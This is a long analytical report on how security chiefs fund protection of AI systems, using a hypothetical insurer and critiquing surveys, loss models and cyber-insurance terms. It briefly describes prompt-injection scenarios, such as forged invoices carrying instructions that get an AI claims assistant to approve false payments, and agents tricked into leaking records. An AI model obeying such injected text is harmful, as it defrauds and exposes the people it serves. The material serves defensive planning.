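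Many companies already buy security expertise. KPMG found that 55% of large US organisations use outside providers for threat intelligence, and Pentera puts average spending on penetration testing at about $300,000 a year, or 12% of the security budget. A CISO willing to test something else less often could spend some of that money on testing AI systems without increasing the total.

If a specialist would cost the insurer $300,000 a year, including benefits and recruitment, and an outside firm charges $12,000 a week, hiring is cheaper only when there are more than 25 weeks of work a year. These prices are invented, and real ones vary widely. If the claims assistant has three major releases a year and each needs four weeks of testing, the outside firm would cost $144,000, less than half as much as the specialist.

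The comparison changes if the specialist also reviews agents' permissions, checks logs and tests the fraud detector, since those jobs could easily fill the rest of the year. Retraining one of the insurer's engineers might require little new money. But if the engineer studied for eight weeks and tested for 12, other projects would lose 20 weeks of work, and the engineer might then leave for a better-paid job. In the ISC2 study, 23% of respondents blamed skills shortages partly on difficulty keeping people with in-demand skills.

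Lending staff suits the insurer best while it is still designing a system. A security engineer who spends three weeks with the claims team could persuade it not to let the assistant approve payments, which would leave less to test or monitor later. This costs three weeks of the engineer's salary, which may not appear in the budget as AI security spending.

### Programmes that leaders see and staff do not

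A board may refuse to pay for more staff because it believes the company already has a programme for managing AI risk. Bromiley reports that 50% of security leaders said their organisation had a formal one, compared with 36% of practitioners asked the same question. Among leaders, 44% said their organisation was still in the early stages of writing AI policy, including some who also reported a formal programme. Bromiley concludes that a programme the staff can't see "is not governing much in practice".

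That warning is reasonable, but it rests on a small sample. Bromiley mentions that one leader described AI as mission-critical. That leader must be the roughly 3% of AI-using leaders who chose none of the other levels, so the survey included only about 35 AI-using leaders. In a group that small, a 14-point gap could easily be due to chance. The leaders and practitioners also took part separately and may have worked at different companies, so the survey can't show that anyone was unaware of a programme at their own company.

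The insurer's board could check its own position without a survey by asking who last tested the claims assistant, when, and what changed as a result. If people can only name a policy document in reply, the company has what leaders call a programme, but probably not what practitioners mean by one.

Even an existing programme may not cover attackers. Over the past year, 63% of the leaders had shifted their priorities towards using AI for defence and 16% towards protection from AI-enabled threats. The answer options did not include defending the company's own AI systems.

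### Whether skill or money runs out first

The main evidence that skill is the tighter limit comes from Pentera, which asked 300 executives to choose their two biggest barriers to securing AI systems.

| Barrier | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Lack of internal expertise | 50% |
| Limited visibility into the use of AI | 48% |
| Lack of security tools made for AI | 36% |
| Unclear methods for testing | 30% |
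| Budget | 17% |

Pentera infers that "resourcing is not the dominant challenge". A finance chief could quote that line and suggest that the CISO find the right people before asking for more money.

The question can't support such a strong conclusion. Executives could choose only two barriers, so one who ranked money third would not be among the 17% who named budget. The other barriers also overlap with money. A CISO who couldn't afford a specialist could truthfully choose "lack of internal expertise", and one who couldn't afford a filter could choose "lack of tools". In the same survey, 21% said they had no budget for securing AI systems but expected to add one within a year. That is more than the 17% who named budget as a barrier, so at least a few executives without a budget chose two other barriers.

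Some respondents also appear to have answered the survey, which took about eight minutes, carelessly. On controls, 75% said they relied on existing tools not made for AI, 11% said they had dedicated AI tools, and 33% said they had no technical controls. The first and last shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% must have said both that they used existing tools and that they had no technical controls.

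More usefully, ISC2 asked what had caused the skills shortages. The most common answer, at 30%, was that the organisation couldn't find people with the right skills. Almost as many respondents, 29%, said it didn't have the budget to hire enough people, and 10% said it could find the right people but not afford them. Respondents could choose several causes, so between 29% and 39% blamed money, making it about as common an obstacle as finding skilled people, and possibly more common.

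The two surveys' results may differ partly because Pentera and ISC2 questioned different groups. Pentera surveyed executives at large companies, two-thirds of whom planned to raise their security budgets. ISC2 asked staff at organisations of every size about security in general. It also found that 39% of organisations had frozen security hiring in the past year. A CISO under a hiring freeze can have plenty of money for software but be unable to hire anyone, and could reasonably describe the problem as a lack of expertise.

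Over time, organizations can also use money to build skills. IT-Online (2026) reports that the security vendor Fortinet attributes the skills shortage partly to too little investment in talent. If the insurer received an extra $300,000, it might not find a specialist within six months. Over two years, it could train two engineers, pay them enough to stay, and hire people to take over their old work. A lack of skills is therefore more likely to be the limit within a single budget year, and a lack of money over a longer period.

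Whether skill matters more than money also depends on the task. Few security teams can test a fraud detector for poisoned data, and a larger budget would not change that quickly. But listing AI systems and reviewing agents' accounts mostly take staff time, so for those tasks money probably matters at least as much as skill.

A CISO can write the request so that it works whether or not the post is filled. The insurer could approve $300,000 for a specialist on the condition that, if the post is still empty after six months, the unspent half goes to outside testers. At $12,000 a week, $150,000 would buy twelve weeks of testing, enough for all three of the year's releases.

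## Interviews on competing with AI adoption for money

The finance chief who reads the CISO's request is also deciding how much to spend on AI itself. Chris Schueler, chief executive of the security firm Cyderes, says he spent three months asking every CISO he spoke to what budget they had received to secure AI. None had received any extra money, according to *Cyderes CEO* (Alspach, 2026), a 9 September article in the trade publication CRN. Schueler says companies expect CISOs either to pay for the protection from their existing budgets or to warn that an attack is only a matter of time.

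Cyderes runs security for other companies, so it stands to gain if their CISOs get more money. The CISOs also had a reason to say they had no money, since a customer who tells a supplier this may get a shorter sales pitch or a lower price. Many companies had not yet approved their 2027 budgets in the summer of 2026, so the answers are weak evidence about next year.

Schueler also didn't say how many CISOs he had asked. If he asked five, chosen at random, and all of them said "none", as many as 45% of companies could still have provided new money (at 95% confidence). If he asked 20, the limit would be 14%. In RH-ISAC's survey of retail and hospitality companies, about 27% of CISOs said that AI security initiatives were bringing in additional money, though some of that was probably for AI tools. BCG says that companies are raising security budgets largely because they have more AI systems to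 secure. Schueler's testimony is therefore good evidence only that some CISOs get nothing extra.

In *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027*, Alspach (2026) reports that Gary Brickhouse, the CISO of GuidePoint Security, expects chief executives to ask harder questions about the return on AI before they ask about its security. Many are still working out whether AI is worth keeping. In the meantime, Brickhouse says, security teams are playing "prevent defense", the American football tactic of giving up small gains to avoid a disastrous one.

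Brickhouse expects more money in 2027, once companies know how they will use AI. His employer, GuidePoint, also sells security, and he gave no figures. But his reasoning fits the earlier case for waiting, because a company that may drop its claims assistant in six months shouldn't buy a three-year licence to protect it. The weakness in waiting is that a trial version connected to real payments is already worth attacking.

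### A survey of 1,600 CISOs

Proofpoint (2026), another security vendor, has a much larger sample. Its survey, from May 2026, covered 100 CISOs in each of 16 countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Some 79% said they were expected to manage AI-related risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise. (The same press release also gives the figure as 78%, and says that it refers to the next two years.)

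The word "proportional" makes this a weaker claim than Schueler's. The insurer's CISO could truthfully be among the 79% if the company doubled its number of AI systems and increased the budget for protecting them by only 50%. The question also combines money with expertise, and AI-related risks include employees pasting customer records into public chatbots as well as attacks.

The CISOs did not blame hostile boards, and the share who said they agreed with their boards on security rose from 64% in 2025 to 85% in 2026. That year, 86% also believed that their controls already dealt effectively with the risks from AI, online software and modern ways of working. This could hurt a budget request, because a finance chief could reasonably ask why those controls need more money. Patrick Joyce, Proofpoint's resident CISO, told Cybersecurity Dive that CISOs "can't own the risk alone", which shifts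 the argument from how much a company should spend to which department should pay.

### Why the AI project gets its money first

Suppose the insurer's claims department proposes spending $5 million to extend the claims assistant to every type of policy. It forecasts savings of $2 million a year, so the project would pay for itself in 30 months. The finance chief can compare that forecast with those for other projects and check later whether the department's costs have fallen.

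The CISO then asks for six weeks of testing before launch. At the earlier price of $12,000 a week, the testers would cost $72,000, but the delay would also postpone about $231,000 of savings. The request now appears to cost $303,000, and the CISO has no equally solid estimate of the losses it would prevent. Most of that cost comes from the delay, so the CISO could argue for the testing much more easily if the testers could work while the claims department was still building the system.

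The head of claims gets the credit for saving $2 million, while the security budget pays for the testers. If an attacker later gets a false invoice approved, the board will probably question the CISO. The claims department therefore has little reason to choose a safer design, such as an assistant that can't approve payments, if that would reduce its savings.

A successful defence may produce no visible result. In advice to chief executives, BCG (2026) calls security "unglamorous" beside other AI projects and says the best they can hope for is that nothing bad happens. A filter might block 40 suspicious invoices in a year, but nobody would know how many contained instructions the AI assistant would have followed. In Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026*, 41% of CISOs admitted that they couldn't connect their work on reducing risk to return on investment.

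At the next budget meeting, the finance chief would see a project that had saved $2 million and a filter that had cost money in a year without incidents.

### AI tools with hours to show

CISOs have an easier time at this meeting when they request AI tools for security work. Suppose a tool that sorts alerts saves each of ten analysts four hours a week. At $75 an hour over 46 working weeks, that time is worth $138,000 a year. The CISO can measure the hours saved during a trial and include the result in the budget request.

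The figure is less reliable than it looks, because the insurer saves cash only if it employs fewer analysts or avoids hiring more, and people may disagree about whether the tool saves time at all. Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners* describes a 2025 survey in which 71% of executives said AI had significantly improved productivity in security work, but only 22% of analysts agreed.

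Exabeam's *From Adoption to Accountability*, a later survey, suggests that these tools are hard to defend too. For the report, a research agency questioned 750 IT decision-makers responsible for security at organisations with at least 500 employees in December 2025.

| Question | Answers allowed | Most common answer | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is driving the change in your 2026 security budget? | Up to three | AI and automation in security operations (44%) | Cloud and hybrid infrastructure (33%) |
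| What would be first at risk if the budget fell by 10%? | Up to three | AI and automation platforms (44%) | Third-party security tools (39%) |
| Which investment is hardest to justify? | One | AI and automation technologies (32%) | Cloud or hybrid infrastructure security (12%) |

Exabeam presents AI as both the main reason for budget increases and the first target for cuts, citing 44% for each. But the two figures may come from different people, and the second is less striking than it sounds. Respondents chose an average of 2.4 of the seven possible cuts, so random choices would have given each cut about 35%.

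The survey barely covers defending AI systems. The first answer is explicitly about security operations, and the list of possible cuts has no entry for protecting the company's own models or agents. The closest answer is "mainstream adoption of AI across the business", which 32% named as a reason for their budget change. Some of those respondents may have received money to protect the AI that other departments were adopting, which would contradict Schueler's impression, but others may just have bought more tools.

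Exabeam sells AI tools for security teams, so the finding that such tools are hard to justify goes against its immediate interest, but the finding also supports its advice that CISOs need better ways to measure their value. Exabeam's CISO, Kevin Kirkwood, says that boards "don't fund faster ticket closure" and want a measurable reduction in risk. If he is right, showing that a tool saves hours may be enough to win initial funding but not to keep it.

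### How CISOs win money

Two academic interview studies describe what CISOs do when they can't prove a return. For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (2015), Moore, Dynes and Chang interviewed 40 executives, mostly CISOs at large organisations. IBM sponsored the study and found most of the participants. For *Cyber security is a dark art* (2022), Da Silva and Jensen interviewed 15 CISOs and six senior leaders at 18 listed companies, mostly UK-based multinationals, between October 2019 and July 2020. Both studies predate the spread of generative AI, and neither measured whether a particular argument led to a larger budget.

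Trust mattered because the leaders could not check what CISOs told them. A non-executive director told Da Silva and Jensen that board members would never have deep expertise and had to trust the CISO, while learning enough to ask the right questions. One CISO said it would be very easy to mislead the board. Another relied partly on "gut feeling" because there was often no data.

Da Silva and Jensen use the term "cyber sophistry" for a CISO's self-serving use of this position. A CISO who predicts ever more sophisticated threats becomes harder to replace and gains influence over spending. The temptation may be greater with attacks on AI systems, because a CISO can choose among laboratory success rates from 3% to 100%. Da Silva and Jensen suggest that companies may need more security expertise at senior levels, possibly in a non-executive role, to challenge such claims. They also acknowledge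 that their study may be biased because the interviewer was a working CISO.

Some CISOs used fear deliberately. One ran war games that terrified the executive committee within half an hour, and another followed each frightening message by explaining what the security team was doing about it. But a chief executive warned that people stop taking "shroud-waving" seriously. A CISO who frightens the board about prompt injection this year and has no incident to report next year may find the next budget request harder.

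Breaches at other companies were a more useful argument in 2015. In interviews by Moore and colleagues, 81% of executives said senior management supported their work. Most put this down to recent breaches in the news, especially the one at health insurer Anthem. The five who said they lacked adequate support worked at companies that had not had a recent security problem.

This seems to conflict with the 2026 IANS survey, in which only 3% of CISOs with growing budgets named a major breach in their industry as the main reason. Both can be true if breaches make a board willing to listen and the CISO then wins the money with other arguments. Attacks on AI agents have not yet caused a loss comparable to the Anthem breach, one that is large, undisputed and at a company that directors recognise as similar to their own.

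In *Inexpert Supervision*, an interview study of how boards oversee security, most of the expert participants said that non-expert boards often ask superficial questions or ask whether something in the news could happen to them. The insurer's CISO could prepare by keeping a short, honest answer about each publicised attack on an AI agent, including why it might not work on the claims assistant. One of Da Silva and Jensen's CISOs did this with ordinary breaches.

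Comparisons with other companies were less persuasive than standards. When Moore and colleagues asked how executives set priorities, the most common answers were industry best practice and frameworks (structured lists of risks and controls, such as NIST's), and the least common was what other companies were doing. Most respondents (64%) thought other companies spent too little on security, so they had little reason to copy those companies. Comparisons would help even less with AI systems, because fewer than a fifth of companies can detect prompt injection and the insurer could match most companies without adding any defences.

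Moore and colleagues' interviewees valued frameworks because they let non-technical executives see the current risk, the planned work and its price in one place. Several also said citing a legal or regulatory requirement was the most reliable way to get a project approved. Yet of the four executives who said management did not support them, three relied mainly on that argument. They may have weakened their case by asking only for the legal minimum, or their boards may have been unwilling to consider any other argument.

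Few of the executives calculated a financial return. One avoided telling the board that there was "a 20% chance of a $20 million breach" in five years, because he didn't think the argument would work. Finance executives may be more receptive than he assumed. When Expel, a security company, surveyed finance leaders, 40% said they could justify higher spending more easily if they saw the reduction in risk as a number, according to CFO Dive. The National CIO Review's *The Security-Finance Disconnect That Costs More Than Breaches* reports that 49% of CISOs in the same survey thought finance had a limited understanding of security risk, and 56% struggled with competing budget priorities.

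One CISO in the 2015 study did find a return he thought would persuade management. After nine months of testing software for security flaws, he concluded that catching them early saved his company $1 million to $2 million. The insurer could make a similar calculation, without guessing how often criminals attack, by comparing the cost of changing the claims assistant during development with the cost of rebuilding it after launch.

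### A share of each AI project

Schueler proposes that companies set aside part of every major AI investment for security controls, though he says he hasn't seen one do it yet. Forrester's *2026 Really Is This Risky* (2026) advises CISOs to move AI security costs from the security budget to the company's AI investments. Forrester argues that paying for all AI security from the security budget is bound to weaken the company's core defences.

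The idea has precedents outside AI. Moore and colleagues describe a security executive who had no budget of his own but could spend up to $1 million on a project from company overhead without asking. Another could not estimate his company's security budget because the company treated security as part of the cost of doing business.

If the insurer set the share at 3%, the $5 million claims project would provide $150,000. That would pay for four weeks of outside testing before each of three releases, with $6,000 left over. In the earlier example, a 5% rise in the insurer's whole security budget left slightly less, $144,000, after covering higher pay and software prices.

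The claims department would barely notice the cost. If the insurer added the $150,000 to the project's budget, the project would take about 31 months to pay for itself instead of 30. If the money came out of the original $5 million, the department would have $4.85 million left for everything else. Either way, the board would see the cost of security alongside the savings it protects, at the time when the board is most willing to spend.

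But a single payment would run out, while the assistant might operate for years. If running it costs $1 million a year, a 3% share would add $30,000 a year, enough for two and a half weeks of testing. Unless the insurer decides at the outset whether that is enough, the CISO will be asking for the rest from the ordinary budget a year later.

### Objections to a fixed share

No evidence supports 3% over 1% or 10%. Under the first Gordon-Loeb formula, a company should spend $150,000 only if its expected loss without new protection is $625,000. If a successful attack would cost $10 million and each attack had a 20% chance of succeeding, the chance of an attack that year would have to be about 31%. In *What Percentage of Your Security Budget Should Go to AI Security*, an article for the security vendor Reco, Nakash (2026) argues that security spending should follow the company's exposure rather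 than a benchmark.

A project's price is also a poor guide to the harm it could do, as these invented examples show.

| Project | Cost | 3% share | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims assistant for all policies | $5 million | $150,000 | False payments |
| Image generator for advertisements | $5 million | $150,000 | Little of value |
| Agent that updates customers' bank details | $200,000 | $6,000 | Diverted insurance payouts |
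| Fifty chatbot subscriptions at $20 a month | $12,000 a year | $360 a year | Customer records that staff paste in |

The insurer would do better to base the charge on what each system can read and do. The claims department might then pay $150,000 for an assistant that approves payments and $30,000 for one that only prepares them for a person to approve. Unlike a flat 3%, that difference would give the department a financial reason to choose the safer design. But someone must assess every project, and the project's manager will argue for the cheaper category.

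Managers could also avoid the charge by hiding projects from review, for example by splitting a large project into several small ones or describing an AI agent as ordinary automation. KPMG warns that many companies still see the CISO as someone who blocks business, and that projects then go ahead without the CISO "in the shadows". A manager who expects to lose $150,000 and six weeks has a strong incentive to hide a project. To discourage this, the finance department could check for AI whenever it approves a purchase, and the CISO could promise a review by a fixed date for projects that pay the charge.

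Some AI tools never have a project budget. An employee can paste claims files into a free chatbot, and a software supplier can add an AI assistant to a product the insurer already uses. Restrictions only partly prevent such use. In Proofpoint's survey, 78% of CISOs said they blocked or restricted employees' use of generative AI, but 76% thought employees were likely to use AI in ways that could expose sensitive data. DIGIT reports that the investment firm Team8 found that unapproved use was rising even though nearly half of the organisations it surveyed restricted AI tools. The CISO would still need central funding to find and protect systems that no department had declared.

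CDW's *Who Should Pay for AI Security?* (2026) questions whether AI security belongs outside the security budget. CDW argues that existing controls can deal with many of the risks, and that the CISO should lead the work because it involves data, identities and applications that security teams already protect. It sees the clearest case for new spending in securing agents and the accounts they use. CDW sells security assessments to CISOs, so it has an interest in keeping CISOs in charge of the money, but the practical concern is sound. If five departments each spent their own share, the insurer could end up with five different filters and nobody to watch their alerts.

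The departments could avoid this by paying into a single fund that the CISO manages. They would then have to trust the CISO to spend it on their projects, and the finance chief might cut the ordinary security budget by the same amount. The CISO should therefore get agreement in advance that the fund comes on top of the ordinary budget.

### Other claims on the money

Even a CISO who wins a larger budget may have to spend the increase on fixing software flaws rather than defending AI systems. CDW reports that the number of flaws disclosed each year rose from roughly 30,000 in 2023 to 50,000 in 2025. It warns that new AI models can find flaws rapidly, which may leave security teams with unbudgeted repair work.

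Only a fraction of these flaws are exploitable at any one company, according to CDW. But if criminals are already exploiting one in software the insurer uses, the CISO can show the board both the attacks and the fix. The CISO has no comparable evidence to support the request to protect the claims assistant from forged invoices.

AI-enabled attacks are also increasing spending on AI tools. At a 2026 security conference, Nate Rollings, CISO of the security vendor Zafran, said AI budgets had gone to revenue-generating work for the past couple of years, according to an account on longform.social. He now sees company leaders paying for AI in security because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software flaws. That money could help the insurer repair its software faster, but it wouldn't protect the claims assistant.

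Companies also have to replace some of their encryption. In August 2024 NIST published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. To adopt them, the insurer would have to find every system that uses the older methods and work with suppliers to replace those methods, probably using some of the engineers who would otherwise review the claims assistant's permissions. The sooner it wants to finish, the more of that work it will have to fund from the same year's budget as the claims assistant.

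Reserving a share of the AI project's budget would protect the claims assistant's $150,000 from these other demands. It would also stop the CISO from using the money to fix a flaw that criminals were already exploiting. The insurer could allow such transfers in an emergency but require the CISO to tell the head of claims which tests would be postponed and for how long.

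## Loss figures, insurance terms and legal duties

A CISO can estimate the cost of a threat by assessing the parts of the risk separately, using figures from breach surveys, or looking at insurance premiums. None of these methods gives a reliable figure for how often AI systems are attacked. A CISO can get funding to meet a legal duty without that figure, but the money may be spent on the wrong things.

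### From a scenario to a range of losses

The method banks most commonly use to model cyber risk is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), according to *Modelling cyber risk*, an article on the financial news site Risk.net. Analysts split a risk into parts they can estimate separately. The Center for Internet Security's *FAIR* explains the main ones. How often losses happen depends on how many attempts attackers make and what share succeed. The size of a loss is the sum of primary losses, such as staff time and replacement costs, and secondary losses, such as fines, court judgments and damage to reputation.

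The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* applies the FAIR method to generative AI. It lists five sources of risk, including employees' unapproved use of AI and attacks by outsiders. Analysts use these to develop scenarios, then estimate the financial loss from each and compare them. The calculation stays the same, so analysts can account for what they know about AI only in the scenarios and estimates.

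Suppose the hypothetical insurer runs a customer-service agent that answers policyholders' questions and can look up their records. The CISO needs a scenario specific enough to price, such as an outsider getting the agent to reveal other policyholders' records within the next 12 months. "Someone might attack the agent" is too vague. For each input, the CISO gives a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The figures here are invented.

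| Input | Low | Middle | High | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | Judgement, since few companies record attempts |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 1% | 5% | 25% | A test of the agent, if the testers resemble real attackers |
| Records revealed in a leak | 1,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | The agent's permissions and query limits |
| Cost per record | $40 | $200 | $1,000 | Suppliers' prices for letters and call centres; judgement for lawsuits and lost customers |

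A computer then picks a value from each range at random, works out whether a leak happens that year and what it costs, and repeats this many thousands of times. This is a Monte Carlo simulation. Assume that the inputs are independent and lognormal, which means that a value five times the middle one is as likely as a fifth of it. Assume also that the insurer would switch the agent off after the first leak. With enough repetitions, the results settle at these values:

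| Outcome in one year | Chance |
|---|---|
| Any leak | 10% |
| A loss of more than $1 million | 5% |
| A loss of more than $5 million | 1.2% |
| A loss of more than $10 million | 0.5% |

The average loss is about $260,000 a year. Multiplying the middle values of the four inputs gives only $50,000, because that leaves out the rare cases in which several inputs are high at once. Leaks costing more than $10 million would happen about once in 200 years, but they account for almost two-fifths of the average.

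A CISO who shows the board only the average hides this spread. The FAIR Institute's sample result has the same weakness. It gives a 5% chance that employees will leak sensitive information through a chatbot in the next year, at a cost of $5 million. The average loss is $250,000, close to the insurer's, but a board could not tell from this result whether a $10 million loss was possible.

Some inputs are also easier for the insurer to measure than others. Its engineers can look up how many records the agent can reach, and testers can measure how often their attacks succeed, but the number of serious attempts is close to a guess. If the finance chief assumes a tenth as many attempts as the CISO does, the average loss falls to about $33,000, and the insurer probably has no records that would show who is right.

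They can still agree to limit the agent's access. If it could reach only a tenth as many records, the average loss in this model would fall by nine-tenths, whichever estimate of attempts they used. The real saving would be smaller, because an investigation costs much the same for 500 records as for 5,000. The exercise may be most useful for finding a control whose value doesn't depend on the estimate they dispute.

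In the FAIR Institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk*, two practitioners analyse a similar leak, focusing on how likely an attempt is to succeed, which they estimate from the strength of the company's controls. That estimate is also a judgement until somebody tests the controls. JP Morgan's CISO, Rohan Amin, told Risk.net that modelling a bank's loss from a particular cyber event was "at best, a guess". Running the simulation a million times would still produce a guess, because it only calculates what the guessed inputs imply.

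### What breaches of AI systems cost

Many CISOs take their loss figures from IBM's annual study of data breaches. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes it as the report that security teams "quietly use to justify next year's budget". For the 2026 edition, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) reports a record average cost of $4.99 million. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that 21% of the organisations had a breach that targeted AI models or applications, up from 13% the year before.

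Every organisation in the study had already been breached, so a CISO would be wrong to tell a board that one company in five suffers a breach involving AI systems each year. If 5% of all companies had a breach of the kind studied in a year, and 21% of those breaches involved AI systems, about 1% of all companies would have had an AI-related breach that year.

The two most common causes, at 27% each, were cloud misconfigurations and compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (which let programs exchange data). This supports extending existing controls to AI systems before buying specialised products.

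IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average loss at a surprising $5.89 million for prompt injection and $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. Yet the public reports of indirect prompt injection trace no loss to the injected text. Ponemon's interviewees spoke in confidence, so they may have described attacks that never became public. They may also have used the terms loosely. Model inversion is very hard to notice, and some respondents may have used the term for incidents in which a chatbot simply printed a customer's details.

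Both averages must rest on few cases, because only about 126 organisations (21% of 602) reported an AI breach of any kind. If 20 of them had reported prompt injection, a single answer of $25 million would have raised the average from $4.9 million, roughly the figure for all breaches, to $5.89 million.

IBM found that 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI. But only 40% of all the organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions meant the same thing, about half of the organisations without an AI breach lacked these controls too. That gap is still large and may well reflect a real benefit from the controls, but people who have just had a breach are also more likely to decide that their controls were not "proper".

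### Why the average fits so few companies

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) bases its cost figures on interviews with people who knew about the breach, such as finance heads and security staff. They marked each cost on a number line instead of giving an exact figure. The total covers detecting the breach, notifying people, responding afterwards and losing business. Part of it is extrapolated, including the value of customers who leave.

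IBM acknowledges that it did not choose the organisations scientifically, so nobody can calculate a margin of error, and it believes its sample leans towards those with mature security or privacy programmes. It also recruits a different sample every year. The rise from 13% to 21% could therefore reflect more attacks, more companies using AI, or different respondents.

The average has other problems for the insurer. In 2026 it was $11.5 million in the United States, more than double the global figure, and $6.29 million in financial services worldwide. The 2025 edition covered only breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, so a leak of 5,000 policyholders' records would be near the bottom of its range. The average is also no help in estimating losses from the claims assistant. If the assistant paid $9,000 on a forged invoice, the insurer would lose money without exposing any records, and none of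 IBM's four categories covers stolen payments.

In IBM's follow-up study in May 2026, 85% of organisations said they planned to spend more on security after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in cyberattacks. Only 64% had planned to spend more after their own breach. SecureWorld concludes that the threat of such models now prompts faster action than a past incident does.

The gap may be mostly due to who answered the question. Of the 456 organisations in the follow-up, 356 had heard of these models. If the 85% is a share of those 356, it equals about 66% of all 456, almost the same as the 64%. These organisations were also reacting to AI-enabled attacks, so the extra money might not protect any of their AI systems.

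### Surveys and formulas that exaggerate losses

Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2016) make a more general case against loss surveys in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*. They point out that a few victims suffer most of the losses, so even a sample that is representative of the population can misrepresent the losses. Surveyors also rarely check the answers. In a survey of 1,000 people, one person's claim to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million.

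Errors in loss surveys tend to inflate the total, because a respondent can overstate a loss a hundredfold but cannot report one below zero. When the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed about 5,000 people on identity theft in 2006, it discarded two implausible answers that would have tripled the national estimate. Rare crimes are even harder to survey. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% falsely claim to be, as much as half of the reported loss could be invented.

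Florêncio and Herley conclude that nobody should have any faith in the surveys they examined. That is too harsh for IBM's study, which covers only organisations that had a breach and does not extrapolate to a whole economy. The study also leaves out the largest breaches, which stops a few enormous losses from dominating the average but removes the disasters a board may care about most.

Their practical advice does apply. They would discard any estimate without a median or another measure of how concentrated the losses are. IBM's announcement gives only averages. In the customer-service example, the median leak costs $1 million and the average $2.6 million, so a finance chief who saw only the average would overestimate the cost of a typical leak.

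Some published formulas are much worse than any survey. *The CFO's Guide to AI Security Budgeting* (2026), published by Data Science & Engineering Experts, a firm that sells AI security assessments, multiplies a company's revenue by the yearly probability of a breach and by an "AI dependency factor" between 0 and 1. For a company with revenue of $25 million, a 10% probability and a factor of 0.4, the "estimated exposure" is $1 million a year.

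The formula treats revenue as loss. Before the 10% probability is applied, it puts the cost of a single incident at $10 million, twice IBM's global average, for a company that takes in $25 million a year. The company would lose that much revenue only if everything that depends on AI stopped for the whole year. If an attack stopped it for two weeks, the lost sales would be about $385,000 and the expected loss $38,500. The lost profit would probably be smaller still, since a company that sells less usually spends less.

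Dependence on AI also does not measure what an attacker could do. A shop that relies heavily on AI to recommend shoes would get a high factor, while a clinic with one little-used chatbot connected to its patients' records would get a low one. The guide gives no source for its 10% either, and it puts the average breach cost in IBM's 2025 study at roughly $4.9 million, but IBM (2025) announced $4.44 million. The firm says its result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but in the two-week example the result is 26 times too high.

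### What insurance companies have done about AI

Underwriters decide what an insurance company will cover and at what price, and the company can lose money if they underestimate the risk. A CISO could therefore learn more from their prices than from a survey. But Florêncio and Herley recount that in 2010 an executive at the insurer Chubb said the industry had "no expected loss data and no financial impact data" on cyber-crime.

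Underwriters are in a similar position with AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls the risk "largely unpriced and invisible", because most of the cover is in older policies that never mention AI. The industry calls this silent cover. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and benefits when customers doubt their existing policies, but other researchers have also found it unclear what those policies cover.

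*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of these, 53% were express cover, 28% were unclear and 20% were exclusions. The researchers relied on insurers' public statements, including marketing, and consider the 53% an upper limit.

| Date | Company | Change |
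|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Armilla | Launched liability cover for AI; raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026 |
| July 2025 | AIUC | Emerged publicly with cover for AI agents, up to $50 million |
| Late 2025 | W. R. Berkley | Filed a broad AI exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary liability |
| December 2025 | Coalition | Announced cover for the cost of responding to deepfakes |
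| January 2026 | Verisk | Its standard exclusions for generative AI took effect |
| March 2026 | HSB | Launched AI liability cover for small businesses |

A CISO who tells the board that "insurers are excluding AI" should say which type of policy they are excluding it from. Verisk's exclusions are optional additions to general liability policies, which mainly cover claims such as bodily injury and property damage. The hypothetical insurer would claim on its own cyber policy for a leak by its customer-service agent. Such policies often cover unauthorised access to a computer system, but the person who tricked the agent may have been allowed to talk to it, and Leung and colleagues note that it is unclear whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access.

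An insurance exclusion for AI can change the budget calculation even if attackers do nothing new. Suppose a leak from an AI system would cost a company $2 million, and its cyber policy pays everything above the first $500,000. If the policy excludes AI-related losses at the next renewal, the company's share of the loss rises from $500,000 to $2 million. The finance chief can read the new clause and see the date it takes effect, which makes it better evidence than most of what the CISO can offer.

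### Proof of controls

Some insurance companies have begun to ask for proof that customers protect their AI systems. AIUC, for example, ties its cover to an audit. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it has, and what earlier tests found. They also suggest asking whether the people in charge can explain the "rule of two", under which an agent should have no more than two of three powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes.

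The insurer's claims assistant has all three, since it reads invoices from strangers, can see policyholders' files and approves payments. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that expressly covers or excludes a closely related combination, and they argue that a company should change the design before looking for insurance.

These questions are largely recommendations, so they don't show what most underwriters ask today. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people about different things, but they suggest that many underwriters are not yet pressing customers hard. A CISO who expects an insurance questionnaire to make the board act may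 have to wait.

### Whether a premium reveals a probability

In a mature insurance market, a CISO could estimate the chance of a loss from the price of insuring against it. Suppose an underwriter quotes $150,000 a year to cover a $5 million loss and expects to pay out 60% of its premiums in claims. The quote implies expected claims of $90,000 a year, or a 1.8% yearly chance of losing the full amount.

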